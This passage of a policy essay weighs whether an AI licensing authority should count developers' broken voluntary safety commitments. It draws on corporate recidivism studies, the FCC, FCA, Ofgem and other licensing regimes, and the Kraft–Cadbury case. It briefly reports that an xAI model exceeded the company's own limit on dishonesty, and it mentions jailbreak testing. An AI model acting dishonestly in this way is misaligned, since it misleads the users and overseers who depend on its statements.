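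Some companies with bad records improve. Simpson and colleagues identified one group of companies that began with a high level of offending and then reduced it steeply. In a study of 4,036 Dutch inland shipping companies, Meester and colleagues found that just under 10% of the companies committed about half of all violations. They also found one group whose violations stayed high, another whose violations fell and a third whose violations rose. An authority that only added up breaches could therefore miss that one company's violations were falling while those of another with the same total were rising.

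*Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that each covered at least five years. Many companies offended occasionally, some offended chronically and others not at all. The review also describes a problem with almost all such data. Inspectors who find a serious violation usually come back to check that the company has fixed it, and may find more violations while they are there. Some of the apparent persistence in offending is therefore a result of repeat inspections. The problem is probably worse for AI developers, because they have no routine inspections and a watchdog that has caught a company once has good reason to read its next safety report closely.

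A company's record may also reflect its size. Lund and Sarin, in *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, found that repeat offending by US public companies is rising, and that repeat offenders are much larger than other offenders. A large company has more employees, more products and more rules to follow, so it may accumulate a worse record without being any less careful. The fairest way to compare AI developers is probably by the number of breaches per occasion on which a commitment applied, such as a major release.

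The definition of a repeat offence also matters. US antitrust enforcers use a narrow one, according to *99 antitrust problems is recidivism one*, a review of the research by the law firm Hausfeld. They count a violation as a repeat only if it followed an earlier one that was recent enough and led to a penalty or judgment. By that standard, the disputed episodes involving OpenAI, Google and xAI could not yet make any of them a repeat offender.

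### Whether a promise predicts conduct

Those studies concern laws, but most of the commitments in AI developers' records were voluntary. A useful comparison is Responsible Care, a programme that the main American trade association for chemical companies created in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

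The programme had some of the same weaknesses as AI safety frameworks. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check the results. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never expelled one for this by the time King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme had worked.

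The study used data on the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. It covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, including the years before the programme began. It weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same part of the industry.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the programme. After joining, members cut their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they warn against concluding that the programme made its members worse. The data still give fairly good reason to doubt that it improved them.

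Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier relative to non-members than they were. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half during the period, so non-members were reducing theirs too.

The study did not measure broken promises, because Responsible Care never specified how far a company had to cut its emissions. A member that improved slowly had not necessarily breached anything. The finding about who joined is more relevant to a fitness test. Companies with poor records had the most to gain from the protection that membership offered. If AI developers behave similarly, an authority should give them credit mainly for evidence that they kept a commitment, rather than for signing one.

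The industry said it had since changed the programme. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. Andrew King later took a more hopeful view of self-regulation in general. He wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes depend on outside pressure, such as the threat of government regulation, and on clear, impartial evaluation of members' compliance.

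*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) is the study closest to the question a licensing authority would face. Short and Toffel found that organisations with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through on commitments to regulate themselves. They concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement.

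This supports the idea that companies have fairly stable habits, which show up in how they treat both laws and voluntary commitments. But Short and Toffel used past compliance with the law to predict whether organisations would keep voluntary commitments. An AI licensing authority would instead be using broken voluntary commitments to predict whether a developer would comply with a licence. That prediction is weaker if some companies take laws seriously but treat voluntary commitments as aspirations.

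### How far these findings apply to AI developers

There are too few frontier developers for anyone to repeat these studies on them. Suppose two of ten developers are unfit, and that unfit companies breach at the 60% rate used earlier. Even a researcher who knew which two were unfit would have a 16% chance of seeing neither breach a commitment and a 36% chance of seeing both do so. Nobody could estimate a likelihood ratio from so few companies. But an authority with ten applicants can investigate each one in depth, which no regulator could do with 1.2 million financial advisers.

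Changes in leadership make an old record less informative, although research suggests that misconduct partly persists within a firm. Egan and colleagues found that when the share of a firm's advisers with new misconduct rose by one percentage point, the share in the following year was about a third of a point higher. Misconduct was also about 40% more common at firms where an owner or executive had a misconduct record. An authority should therefore find out who made the decision that led to a breach and whether that person can still make similar ones. A departure doesn't always count in a company's favour, since the people who leave after a broken promise may be the ones who wanted to keep it, as Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI suggests.

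SB 53 is starting to make it possible to test whether companies that break voluntary commitments also break laws. If the companies that broke the most commitments before it took effect also violate it most often, an authority would have much better grounds for using the older record. If they don't, the authority should probably give that record little weight. The test will take several years and require some official findings.

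The lack of an agreed outcome is harder to fix. King and Lenox could compare companies' promises with their factories' toxic emissions because the law required every large facility to report them. They noted that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no equivalent measure. The catastrophes that the commitments are meant to prevent are too rare to count, and developers write most of the reports about less serious incidents themselves. Researchers could test whether breaches predict more breaches, but this would not show that companies with more breaches are more dangerous.

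Competition may be the biggest difference. King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with American nuclear power, where self-regulation had a much better reputation. The nuclear industry's own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, dealt with fewer companies, and regulation shielded those companies from much competition. The Institute also had the backing of a government regulator. It twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in having few companies, but they compete much harder, and government officials have far weaker powers over them.

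### Breaches under commercial pressure

A developer could cite the second row of the table in its defence, arguing that it broke its commitment because its rivals were racing ahead, that almost any company would have done the same, and that the breach therefore shows nothing about its character.

This argument is sound as a comparison between companies. If 90% of unfit companies and 80% of fit ones breach their commitments, a company that has already breached has an 82% chance of doing so again in similar circumstances, and one with a clean record has an 81% chance of breaching, so refusing a licence to the first and granting one to the second would achieve almost nothing.

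But those figures are alarming in themselves. A licensing authority most needs to predict how a company will behave under commercial pressure, because companies rarely have a reason to drop a safeguard without that pressure. An authority that expects four out of five licensees to abandon their safeguards in a race should not be reassured that they are all alike. It might reasonably conclude that the example used the wrong definition of fitness, and that a company that gives up important safeguards whenever a rival gets ahead is unfit, even if it is otherwise honest and competent. On that definition, a breach under pressure is strong evidence of unfitness, and most of the industry might fail the test.

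The developer's better reply is that a licence would change the competitive pressure it faces. A voluntary commitment puts a company at a disadvantage to rivals that never made one, whereas a licence condition would also bind its licensed competitors. Anthropic's 2026 revision relied on similar reasoning. A company might sincerely want to follow a rule that applies to everyone, yet be unwilling to follow it alone.

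This is plausible and would be true of some companies, but others would use it as a convenient excuse. Licensing also wouldn't remove all the pressure, because foreign competitors might fall outside the system, and investors and launch dates would still matter. The most informative past breaches are therefore those that competition does little to excuse. One kind is a breach of a duty that already bound the company's main rivals, like the duties SB 53 now places on large developers. Another is a failure to do something easy, such as publishing the results of a test the company had already run, although disorganisation can sometimes explain that.

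How a company behaved around the breach can also help separate the two explanations. Imagine two developers face the same rival and both release a model without a promised test. One announces beforehand that it is skipping the test and explains why. The other says nothing and lets the public believe it ran the test. Competition could explain both early releases, but it is a much weaker excuse for the second company's silence.

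## How other licensing regimes weigh past conduct

Licensing authorities in other industries have judged applicants' records for decades, mostly by looking for convictions, breaches of earlier licences and lies to officials. The main Australian, British and American rules don't name a company's broken promises as a ground for refusal, but some are broad enough to include them. Britain's financial regulator expressly counts breaches of codes that are not law.

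Australia's High Court held in a 1990 broadcasting case that the phrase "fit and proper" has no precise meaning on its own and that its meaning depends on the activity involved. A law that licensed AI developers would therefore have to specify which past conduct matters or let the licensing authority decide case by case.

### Rules that look for breaches of law or licence

The Australian state of Victoria has more than 70 regulators, which run over 500 licensing schemes. The Victorian Government's *Victorian Framework for Fit and Proper Tests* (2024) aims to make the schemes' fitness tests simpler and more consistent. *Guidance on Adopting Model Legislative Provisions* (2025), from Victoria's Department of Treasury and Finance, supplies optional model clauses for drafters to copy.

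Under the model clause on past compliance, the regulator asks whether the applicant holds or has held a licence under the same law or an equivalent Australian one. If so, it considers whether the applicant contravened that licence and whether any authority suspended or revoked it. A separate clause covers criminal offences, including pending charges. Drafters can also require applicants to disclose the results of earlier licence applications.

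The first applicants for an AI licence would have nothing to report under the compliance clause, because nobody has held such a licence before. Even a violation of SB 53 would fall outside the clause, since SB 53 isn't a licensing law. The framework itself is broader, and one of its examples of relevant history is a breach of workplace safety regulations by someone who wants permission to work in construction. By that standard, an SB 53 violation would count, but a broken voluntary commitment still wouldn't.

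Victoria's framework lets regulators assess an applicant's character when the risk is extreme. Its example is an applicant who had breached a code of practice on wastewater management, so a broken safety commitment could plausibly count too. But Victoria's Department of Treasury and Finance considers such assessments subjective and wants regulators to avoid them except in unusual cases. Frontier AI might qualify, since the framework lists a gaming licence as an example of extreme risk.

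The framework suggests looking back three years for the least risky activities that need a fitness test, five years for riskier ones and ten for the riskiest. Ten years would cover every AI safety framework published so far. A fixed period is easy to apply, but an old breach within it counts as much as a recent one.

The department also prefers mandatory tests, in which the regulator must grant the licence if the applicant meets every requirement and refuse it otherwise. This protects applicants from arbitrary decisions, but a badly chosen requirement could do a lot of damage. Of the Dutch chemical companies that Kluin and colleagues studied, 93.8% had at least one violation, so requiring a clean record would have closed almost all of them. The department accepts discretion in some cases. In one of its examples, an inspector finds a loose bolt on a gun owner's safe but lets the owner keep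 the licence, because the owner fixes the bolt immediately and has no history of non-compliance.

The framework advises against using a fitness test if every applicant presents the same level of risk. This would apply to frontier AI if competition led nearly every developer to drop its safeguards.

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, is stricter about proof. For many years it had no written policy on character and weighed so many factors that its decisions were sometimes inconsistent. In 1986 it decided that, apart from breaches of its own rules and policies, it would generally consider only adjudicated findings of certain kinds of misconduct, such as lying to a government agency or breaking competition law in broadcasting. In 1990 it decided this was too narrow and added all felonies, the more serious crimes. It still required an adjudicated finding,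 except for misconduct so bad as to "shock the conscience". An FCC judge confirmed in *In the Matter of Arm & Rage, LLC* (2023) that the 1990 policy remained in effect, and FindLaw's *Character evaluation of broadcast applicants* still listed it among the current rules in January 2025.

Requiring an adjudicated finding can protect people accused of serious misconduct. The FCC once renewed a company's radio licences although prosecutors had charged its president with possessing and exhibiting child pornography. The court had put him on probation without entering a judgment of guilt. An AI licensing authority with the same rule would be unlikely to count a watchdog's analysis of a company's safety framework against it.

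Even a conviction doesn't automatically cost a broadcaster its licence. The FCC considers eight factors:

- how wilful the misconduct was
- how frequent it was
- how recent it was
- how serious it was
- whether managers or owners took part
- what the licensee did to put it right
- the licensee's record of following FCC rules
- any rehabilitation

In the Arm & Rage case, a jury had convicted Joseph Armstrong, the owner of a Tennessee radio station, of filing a tax return that he knew left out a profit of about $330,000. The FCC's enforcement staff argued that someone who had lied to one government agency might lie to another. The judge weighed the mitigating factors and found that the conviction didn't disqualify him, according to *ALJ Declines to Rubber Stamp EB Position on License Revocation*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley. The FCC can also be harsher than its policy suggests. The New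 York State Broadcasters Association describes a case in which the FCC relied on misdemeanours, or less serious crimes, though these had also led to convictions.

The FCC case most relevant to AI developers concerns a precaution that a company adopted and then ignored. Michael Rice owned three companies that ran five radio stations. After prosecutors charged him with sexually abusing children, the companies told the FCC that they had excluded him from management, but he remained heavily involved. The FCC revoked their licences for his convictions and for the false reports, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision. Judge Merrick Garland wrote for the court in *Contemporary Media, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000) that the FCC relies heavily on its licensees' honesty because they largely police themselves.

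Rice's companies asked for credit for excluding him. Because they hadn't really done it, the court treated the supposed precaution as making their case worse. The companies also conceded that intentional misrepresentation alone would justify revocation. An AI developer that lied to a licensing authority about following its voluntary framework would be in much the same position. So far, though, developers have mostly made their assurances to the public, and the FCC's policy mainly concerns lies to government.

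### Rules that reach beyond the law

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has the clearest rule on non-binding standards. Under *COND 2.5 Suitability*, its guidance on whether a firm is fit and proper, the FCA may consider whether the firm has contravened laws, regulators' rules, codes of practice or "relevant industry standards". One example is the Non-Investment Products Code, a voluntary code for dealing in products such as foreign exchange and bullion. The FCA considers the code's status and the nature of the breach, such as whether the firm "flouted or ignored" the code. This guidance dates from July 2022, and a 2025 FCA paper lists changes to that part of the handbook among the proposals the FCA did not take forward.

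Whether a code is binding therefore affects how much a breach matters, but the FCA can count the breach either way. This approach would readily cover something like the Seoul commitments, a single text that many companies signed. A safety framework fits less well because it is one company's own document rather than an industry standard. But the FCA's list is not exhaustive, and the FCA also considers more generally whether a firm conducts its business with integrity and in compliance with proper standards. A company's record of following its own framework could be relevant to that.

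The words "flouted or ignored" would also help to distinguish between the disputed AI cases. A company that read an unclear rule in its own favour has behaved better than one that knew what the rule meant and disregarded it, even if both released the same model without the same safeguard.

The FCA has separate criteria, updated on 1 September 2026, for individuals in important roles. Under *FIT 2.1 Honesty, integrity and reputation*, it considers court findings, settlements, investigations, justified complaints and even a regulator's private criticism, as well as whether the person has been candid with regulators. No breach automatically makes someone unfit. *FIT 1.3 Assessing fitness and propriety* lists relevant factors, including dishonesty, whether the person knew the conduct broke the rules, how long ago it happened, whether it was part of a pattern, and what the person has done since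 to address the causes. Seniority can make a breach more serious.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can consider past conduct even if it was lawful. It always treats dishonesty as relevant, including dishonesty outside its own rules, and it may count behaviour that shows a willingness to disregard ethical obligations. It also counts breaches of standards similar to its own. However, there must be a material risk that the person will break the FCA's rules, not just a remote or speculative one, unless the misconduct is relevant for another reason, such as damage to public confidence.

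The similarity test would suit AI licensing well. Suppose a licence requires a developer to test every model for cyberattack capability before release. If the developer had voluntarily promised to run the same test and then skipped it, that would be fairly direct evidence of how it might treat the licence condition. Failing to fund a promised research programme would be much weaker evidence, even if that failure had attracted more attention.

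Ofgem, which regulates energy in Great Britain, uses even broader wording. Since March 2021 its licences have required gas and electricity suppliers to ensure that their senior people are fit and proper. Suppliers must consider whether a senior person was responsible for serious misconduct or mismanagement in a regulated activity, "whether unlawful or not". In *Introducing a general ongoing fit and proper requirement* (2025), Ofgem proposed to extend this duty to other energy companies, drop the word "serious", and include misconduct outside regulated industries, even if no regulator had acted on it. (The document's draft condition for suppliers still has the narrower wording, apparently by mistake.) Ofgem asked for comments by 31 October 2025 and, depending on the responses, planned a further statutory consultation that winter.

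This duty requires the licensed company to assess individuals. In an AI version, a developer might have to assess whether the executive who approved a release without a promised test had been guilty of mismanagement. Ofgem would not treat such a finding as automatically disqualifying. It suggests the company could limit the person's influence over decisions instead, though Ofgem could order the company to remove them if that didn't reduce the risk enough. A continuing duty also deals with changes of leadership. Ofgem complains that when it checks people only at the application stage, it has little power to stop a company from hiring someone unsuitable later. Someone it would have rejected can also buy a company that is already licensed.

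The Gambling Commission, which licenses gambling in Great Britain, has the least specific criteria. They cover identity and ownership, finances, integrity, competence and criminality. Integrity includes honesty, trustworthiness and willingness to comply with regulatory responsibilities. According to its *Licensing, Compliance and Enforcement Policy*, a consultation response published in June 2022, the Commission considers complaints about an applicant and investigations by other regulators. It also uses open-source checks to look for a history of problems or business failure.

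An official with these criteria could probably consider everything the Midas Project has published about an AI developer, but the developer couldn't tell in advance how much any of it would matter. Respondents to the consultation raised this problem and asked the Commission to define "willingness to comply" and "history of the applicant". The Commission declined, saying that it would give specific examples to any applicant it had concerns about. Those examples help with an appeal, but they come too late for the company to change what it did.

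### Whether a supplier is responsible now

Procurement officials in the United States also weigh past conduct when they choose suppliers. Under the long-standing text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, they may award contracts only to responsible suppliers, and one of the requirements is a satisfactory record of performance, integrity and business ethics. An agency can also debar a company, which excludes it from new contracts across the federal government, generally for no more than three years. The government began rewriting the regulation in 2025, so these details may change.

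The regulation allows debarment only to protect the government, not to punish the company. The official therefore has to decide whether the company is responsible now. A conviction or civil judgment for fraud can be a ground for debarment, as can a serious failure to perform a government contract. Without a conviction or judgment, the official has to find that the misconduct more likely than not occurred. If there is a ground, the company has to show that it is now responsible and that debarment is unnecessary.

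Suppose two suppliers falsified test results two years ago. One reported itself, dismissed the managers responsible and brought in outside inspectors. The other denied it until investigators found the original data, and still has the same managers in charge. The official could reasonably debar only the second company, because exclusion is treated as protection. This approach also gives companies a strong reason to report their own misconduct.

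A catch-all ground covers any other cause serious enough to affect a company's present responsibility. In principle this might include a broken public promise about safety. It would be more straightforward for an agency to write the developer's safety framework into a contract, because a serious failure to follow the framework would then also be a failure to perform the contract.

### How the regimes compare

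| Regime | Conduct counted | Proof required | Time limit | Mitigating factors | Automatic refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria's model clauses | Breach, suspension or revocation of earlier licences, and specified offences | Mostly official records, though pending charges can count | Drafters choose; the framework suggests 3, 5 or 10 years | Mainly in discretionary tests | Yes, in the mandatory tests that Victoria prefers |
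| FCA, firms | Breaches of laws, rules, codes and industry standards; convictions; investigations | No fixed standard | None stated | Status of the code and nature of the breach | No |
| FCA, individuals | Breaches of rules, dishonesty, and some unethical conduct | No fixed standard | None, but older breaches may count for less | Training, remorse and rehabilitation | No |
| Gambling Commission | Crime, complaints, investigations and a history of problems | No fixed standard; open sources allowed | None stated | None listed, but it promises a proportionate approach | None stated |
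| Ofgem's proposal | Misconduct or mismanagement by senior people, lawful or not | No regulatory action needed | None for misconduct | Limits on the person's role | No |
| FCC | Breaches of its own rules, felonies, and some dishonesty and competition cases | An adjudicated finding for outside misconduct, unless it shocks the conscience | None, but recency matters | The eight listed factors | No |
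| US federal contracting | Fraud, serious contract failures and other serious causes | A conviction or judgment, or proof that misconduct was more likely than not | Debarment generally lasts up to three years | Self-reporting, cooperation, discipline and new controls | Generally no |

Most of these regimes allow discretion after a finding of misconduct. Even a company found unfit can sometimes stay in business, as Uber did in London and the casino operator Crown did in Melbourne.

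The result for an AI developer could depend heavily on which rules an authority copied. Suppose the authority has established that xAI broke its own limit on dishonesty by releasing Grok Code Fast 1. The release would not count under Victoria's compliance clause, because xAI held no licence, or under the FCC's policy, because there was no adjudicated finding. It could count under the FCA's approach, and the authority would ask what status the limit had and whether xAI had simply ignored it. Under Ofgem's proposal, the authority would look at the executives who approved the release. A contracting official would ask whether xAI now follows its limits, and its later release of Grok 4.1 Thinking, which met the limit, would be some evidence that it does. None of these approaches would be likely to lead to a refusal over the Grok Code Fast 1 release alone.

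### Kraft and the Somerdale factory

The closest precedent for official action over a broken voluntary statement comes from takeover regulation. In September 2009 the American food company Kraft announced that it wanted to buy Cadbury, the British chocolate maker. Cadbury was planning to close its Somerdale factory, near Bristol, and move production to Poland. Kraft said it believed it could keep Somerdale open, and repeated this later in the bid. It took control of Cadbury in early February 2010. About a week later it announced that Somerdale would close, with the loss of around 400 jobs. Kraft said the move to Poland had turned out to be too far advanced.

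The Takeover Panel, which regulates British takeovers, publicly criticised Kraft that May. It accepted that Kraft had honestly believed what it said. But the Panel's code required high standards of care and accuracy, so Kraft also needed a reasonable basis for its belief. The Panel found that Kraft had no such basis because it knew too little about Cadbury's plans. The Panel didn't make Kraft keep the factory open, and Kraft held no licence that the Panel could revoke.

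The Panel therefore faulted Kraft for making the statement, not for going back on it. An AI licensing authority could similarly ask whether a company had good reason, when it made a commitment it later broke, to think it could keep it. By that test, Anthropic could have been right in 2026 to drop its promise to pause and still deserve criticism for having made it so firmly, which is close to what Oliver Habryka argues. Anthropic could answer that in 2023 the higher thresholds were years away and nobody knew what the safeguards would involve. An authority might accept that as a reason for the mistake, but this uncertainty would also have been a reason to promise less.

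The Panel later changed its code to make such statements clearer. From 2011 it generally held bidders to their stated plans for 12 months, unless circumstances changed materially. Pfizer's failed bid for AstraZeneca in 2014 raised doubts about how firmly this bound a company. Since January 2015 the code has distinguished between two kinds of statement:

- A post-offer undertaking is binding. It has to state how long it lasts and any exceptions, and it must be specific enough for others to judge objectively whether the company has kept it. The Panel can require an independent supervisor and can ask a court to enforce the undertaking.
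- A post-offer intention statement is not binding, but it must be an accurate account of what the company intends and have reasonable grounds. A company that changes its mind within 12 months, or another period it has specified, must consult the Panel and normally has to explain itself publicly.

Companies have been willing to give binding undertakings under this system. For example, when the Japanese company SoftBank bought the chip designer Arm in 2016, it undertook to at least double Arm's British workforce within five years.

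AI developers could label their commitments in the same way. If Anthropic had called its promise to pause an intention, people who joined because of it would have known that it might change. Calling it an undertaking would have made it hard for the company to describe dropping it as an ordinary revision. Some developers would probably label everything an intention, but they would then get less credit for their commitments and would still have to explain any change of plan. For commitments that companies have already made, an authority would have to use the text, and what staff said about it at the time, to work out how firmly each company had bound itself.

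## Whether it is fair and wise to count voluntary promises

A company that gives a binding undertaking in a British takeover knows beforehand how the Takeover Panel can respond to a breach. AI developers had no such warning when they published their safety frameworks, so an authority that counts broken voluntary promises against them has to show that this is fair. It also has to consider that companies may make fewer promises, since that is the easiest way to avoid breaking them.

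### The argument for counting them

The argument has four premises:

1. The company made the promise freely.
2. It gained trust by making it.
3. It broke the promise.
4. It now asks the authority to trust it again.

If all four are true, the authority seems entitled to some doubt. People often reason this way about each other. Someone who lent a friend money and was never repaid will hesitate to lend again, even if no court would have enforced the loan.

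Companies mostly made their promises freely, and Holden Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he expected them to push back on anything they couldn't achieve. They did face some pressure, since a company that refused to sign alongside its rivals at a government summit would have looked reckless. But that pressure is a better excuse for signing a vague joint text than for adding detailed rules of one's own. Since January 2026, large developers have had less choice, because SB 53 requires them to publish a framework.

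Companies gain different amounts of trust from voluntary promises. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the bill would make compulsory, which helped it argue as a company that already did what it wanted the law to require. xAI exceeded its limit on dishonesty a week after publishing it, so few people can have come to rely on the limit. A company that gained nothing from a promise deserves less blame for breaking it. The breach may still help predict its conduct, because a company that ignores its own week-old rule might also ignore a licence condition.

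The argument also applies only if the developer actually broke a commitment. An announced revision like Anthropic's in February 2026 doesn't clearly count as a breach, and several accusations against OpenAI and Google depend on how one interprets the commitment.

A company applying for a licence is asking for less trust if the licence lets government staff check most of its work, or if it also binds the company's rivals.

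In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed regulating frontier developers with penalties that rise with repeated violations, so it accepts that a record of lawbreaking should count. However, one optional safeguard against overreach would stop an agency from disadvantaging a developer "on grounds unrelated to the model's evaluation record or capabilities". A skipped safety test might still count under that wording, but a broken promise to fund research probably wouldn't.

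### The objection that nobody warned them

A company could object that nobody told it these promises would affect a licence. If it had known, it might have kept them, worded them more carefully or never made them. There is some evidence for this in Karnofsky's statement that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had shared critics' view that loosening a commitment is inherently dishonourable. A licence is worth far more to a company than its critics' approval, so the prospect of losing one would presumably have made Anthropic even more cautious.

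The usual reply is that refusing a licence protects the public and doesn't punish the applicant. The classic American authority is the US Supreme Court's decision in *Hawker v. New York* (1898). Hawker was a doctor who had received a ten-year prison sentence for performing an abortion in 1878. In the 1890s New York made it a crime for anyone with a felony conviction to practise medicine. Hawker treated a patient in 1896 and was fined $250. He argued that the state was adding to his punishment under a law passed long after the offence, which the US Constitution forbids.

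The Supreme Court ruled against him. Justice Brewer wrote that the state was "not seeking to further punish a criminal, but only to protect its citizens" from doctors of bad character. A state could require good character as well as medical knowledge, and could decide what counted as evidence of good character.

By this reasoning, a licensing authority could consider what AI developers did before any licensing law existed. But the decision doesn't reach as far as it may seem to:

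- **The conduct has to bear on fitness.** The Court distinguished two earlier cases, *Cummings v. Missouri* and *Ex parte Garland*, in which it had struck down oaths about past conduct that clergymen and lawyers had to swear in order to keep working. Many of the matters in those oaths had nothing to do with the work. A skipped test for biological weapons risk clearly has something to do with running a frontier developer.
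- **Hawker had committed a crime.** Brewer wrote that the violation mattered and the conviction was only the evidence of it, so an authority might be able to prove a violation in other ways. But a company that broke a purely voluntary promise violated no law. The opinion does let a legislature use whatever is "ordinarily connected with bad character" as evidence, which might cover broken promises if the legislature said so.
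- **The case is about what the Constitution allows.** A rule can be constitutional and still be unfair.

Three justices dissented. Justice Harlan objected that New York had ignored Hawker's present character and taken away his profession without a hearing, although he might by then have become "a new man". A fitness test can meet this objection if officials look at how the company behaves now and listen to its side. Harlan's other point is harder to answer. He wrote that if the ban had already been law when Hawker committed the offence, nobody would have doubted that it was part of the punishment. Passing the ban later does not seem to change that.

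A better answer to the objection from notice is that a company that knowingly released a model without a promised test knew it was breaking its word, even though it didn't know that a licence might depend on keeping it. It also knew that people trust promise-breakers less. Similarly, Hawker knew in 1877 that an abortion was a crime, though not that it would bar him from his profession two decades later. The company can therefore fairly complain about a consequence it had no reason to expect, such as automatic refusal, but not about officials now doubting its assurances.

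### Counting only breaches after an announced date

An authority could largely avoid the problem by announcing a date and counting only breaches after it. Companies could then withdraw any promise they didn't intend to keep.

This would be fairer, but the authority would lose evidence that it can't replace. Before the date, companies kept or broke their promises with no licence at stake. Afterwards, a clean record may show only that a company behaves well when its licence depends on it. That is still useful, since a licence holder will always be in that position, but it is weaker evidence of what the company will do where officials can't see.

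The natural cutoff date is 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. An authority that used it could consider the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenAI's missing risk tiers, but would have to ignore the clearest case, xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025.

A reasonable compromise would be to apply the date to honest failures but not to deception, because no company needed advance warning that it shouldn't mislead the public about its safeguards.

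### Two companies with different ambitions

Counting breaches can also penalise the companies that promised most. Suppose firm A makes 20 safety promises and keeps 16, while firm B makes two and keeps both. If each promise involves the same amount of safety work, A has four breaches and B has none, even though A's kept promises involved eight times as much work.

| Measure | Firm A | Firm B | Which looks better | How to improve the score without becoming safer |
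|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of breaches | 4 | 0 | B | Promise less |
| Share of promises kept | 80% | 100% | B | Add promises that are easy to keep |
| Promised safety work done | 16 | 2 | A | Promise work that was going to happen anyway |

The measures also differ in whether they give companies a reason to make another promise. Suppose each firm is considering one more, which it has an 80% chance of keeping. If officials count breaches, neither firm should make the promise, because it can only add to the total. If they look at the share kept, firm A's expected share stays at 80%, but firm B's falls from 100% to 93%, so firm B should not make the promise. Only the third measure gives both firms a reason to make the promise and keep it.

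Firm A could also raise its share from 80% to 90% by making 20 trivial promises and keeping them all.

Measuring safety work has a different fault, in that it doesn't test whether the company is reliable. A company could skip its most important test and make up for it with plenty of routine work elsewhere. Officials who measure work also have no reason to count only the work that companies promised. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's recent steps as voluntary. The delay is substantial safety work, but it would add nothing to a tally of kept promises.

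Firm B could easily be no more reliable than firm A, despite its perfect record. A company that keeps 80% of its promises has a 64% chance of keeping any two of them, if they are independent.

The authority would do better to list important safeguards and ask both firms which ones they have, whether or not they promised them. It could then ask firm A why it broke four promises and whether it told anyone. Licensing B and refusing A would be perverse if A had only published four reports late, while B had never tested its models for dangerous capabilities because it never promised to.

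### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

SB 53 already offers some evidence of how companies behave when a promise becomes legally binding. Anthropic pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy when it endorsed the bill, but wrote a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, calls the framework "significantly thinner" than the voluntary policy because it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Gallagher adds that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, since Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass.

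Anthropic explained the arrangement differently in December 2025, saying the new framework would serve SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. The Responsible Scaling Policy would set out what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. This makes some sense, because a company can experiment more freely in a document that doesn't expose it to fines. The compliance framework also isn't thinner in every respect. According to Anthropic in July 2026, it covers cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear weapons, and harmful manipulation, which the voluntary policy's thresholds do not.

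But Anthropic also wrote in December that SB 53 would ensure companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improved or competition intensified. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It did so openly, but the law didn't require it to, because the promise was in the voluntary document.

OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. One would expect a company trying to limit its liability to make such a split, but neither case proves that this was the motive.

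If a licensing authority also counted breaches of voluntary documents, companies would lose the one place where they can be ambitious at little legal risk. Many would probably cut their voluntary policies down to match the legal ones. That could be a loss, because strict promises sometimes work. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's policy made its models harder to "jailbreak" (to trick into bypassing their safeguards) for certain dangerous uses. This work needed help from busy teams across the company, and because of the policy, they all knew it was a priority. He isn't sure that the result justified the effort.

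Companies could keep some of this benefit by stating goals and how likely they are to meet them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example. In February 2026 the company set a goal of being able, by 1 January 2027, to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme (outsiders whom it rewards for finding them) combined. It said it had "moderate confidence" of succeeding, and reported in October that it had met the goal. An authority shouldn't give much weight to one missed goal of this kind. But if a company missed most of the goals it had called likely, officials would have good reason to discount its next forecast.

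### Pressure to find that a model is safe

Strict promises can also distort the risk assessments that trigger them. Under Anthropic's old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a pause. Karnofsky describes an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he expects honest risk reports to be easier to write now that an alarming conclusion has less drastic consequences for the company.

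Karnofsky led the change, so he had a reason to make the old policy look bad, but he was also admitting something unflattering about his own employer, and the mechanism is plausible. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, point out another bad incentive. If Anthropic had kept the promise to pause and relied on its exception for reckless rivals, it would have been tempted to argue that its own models added little to the overall risk, even when they added a lot. They conclude that it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, though they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse.

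A licensing authority that counted breaches would add to this pressure. A company whose model crossed a threshold would have to either honour an expensive promise or break it and risk its licence. It could avoid both by finding that the model hadn't crossed it. Its record would look clean, but this would be worse than an open breach because nobody outside the company would know about the danger.

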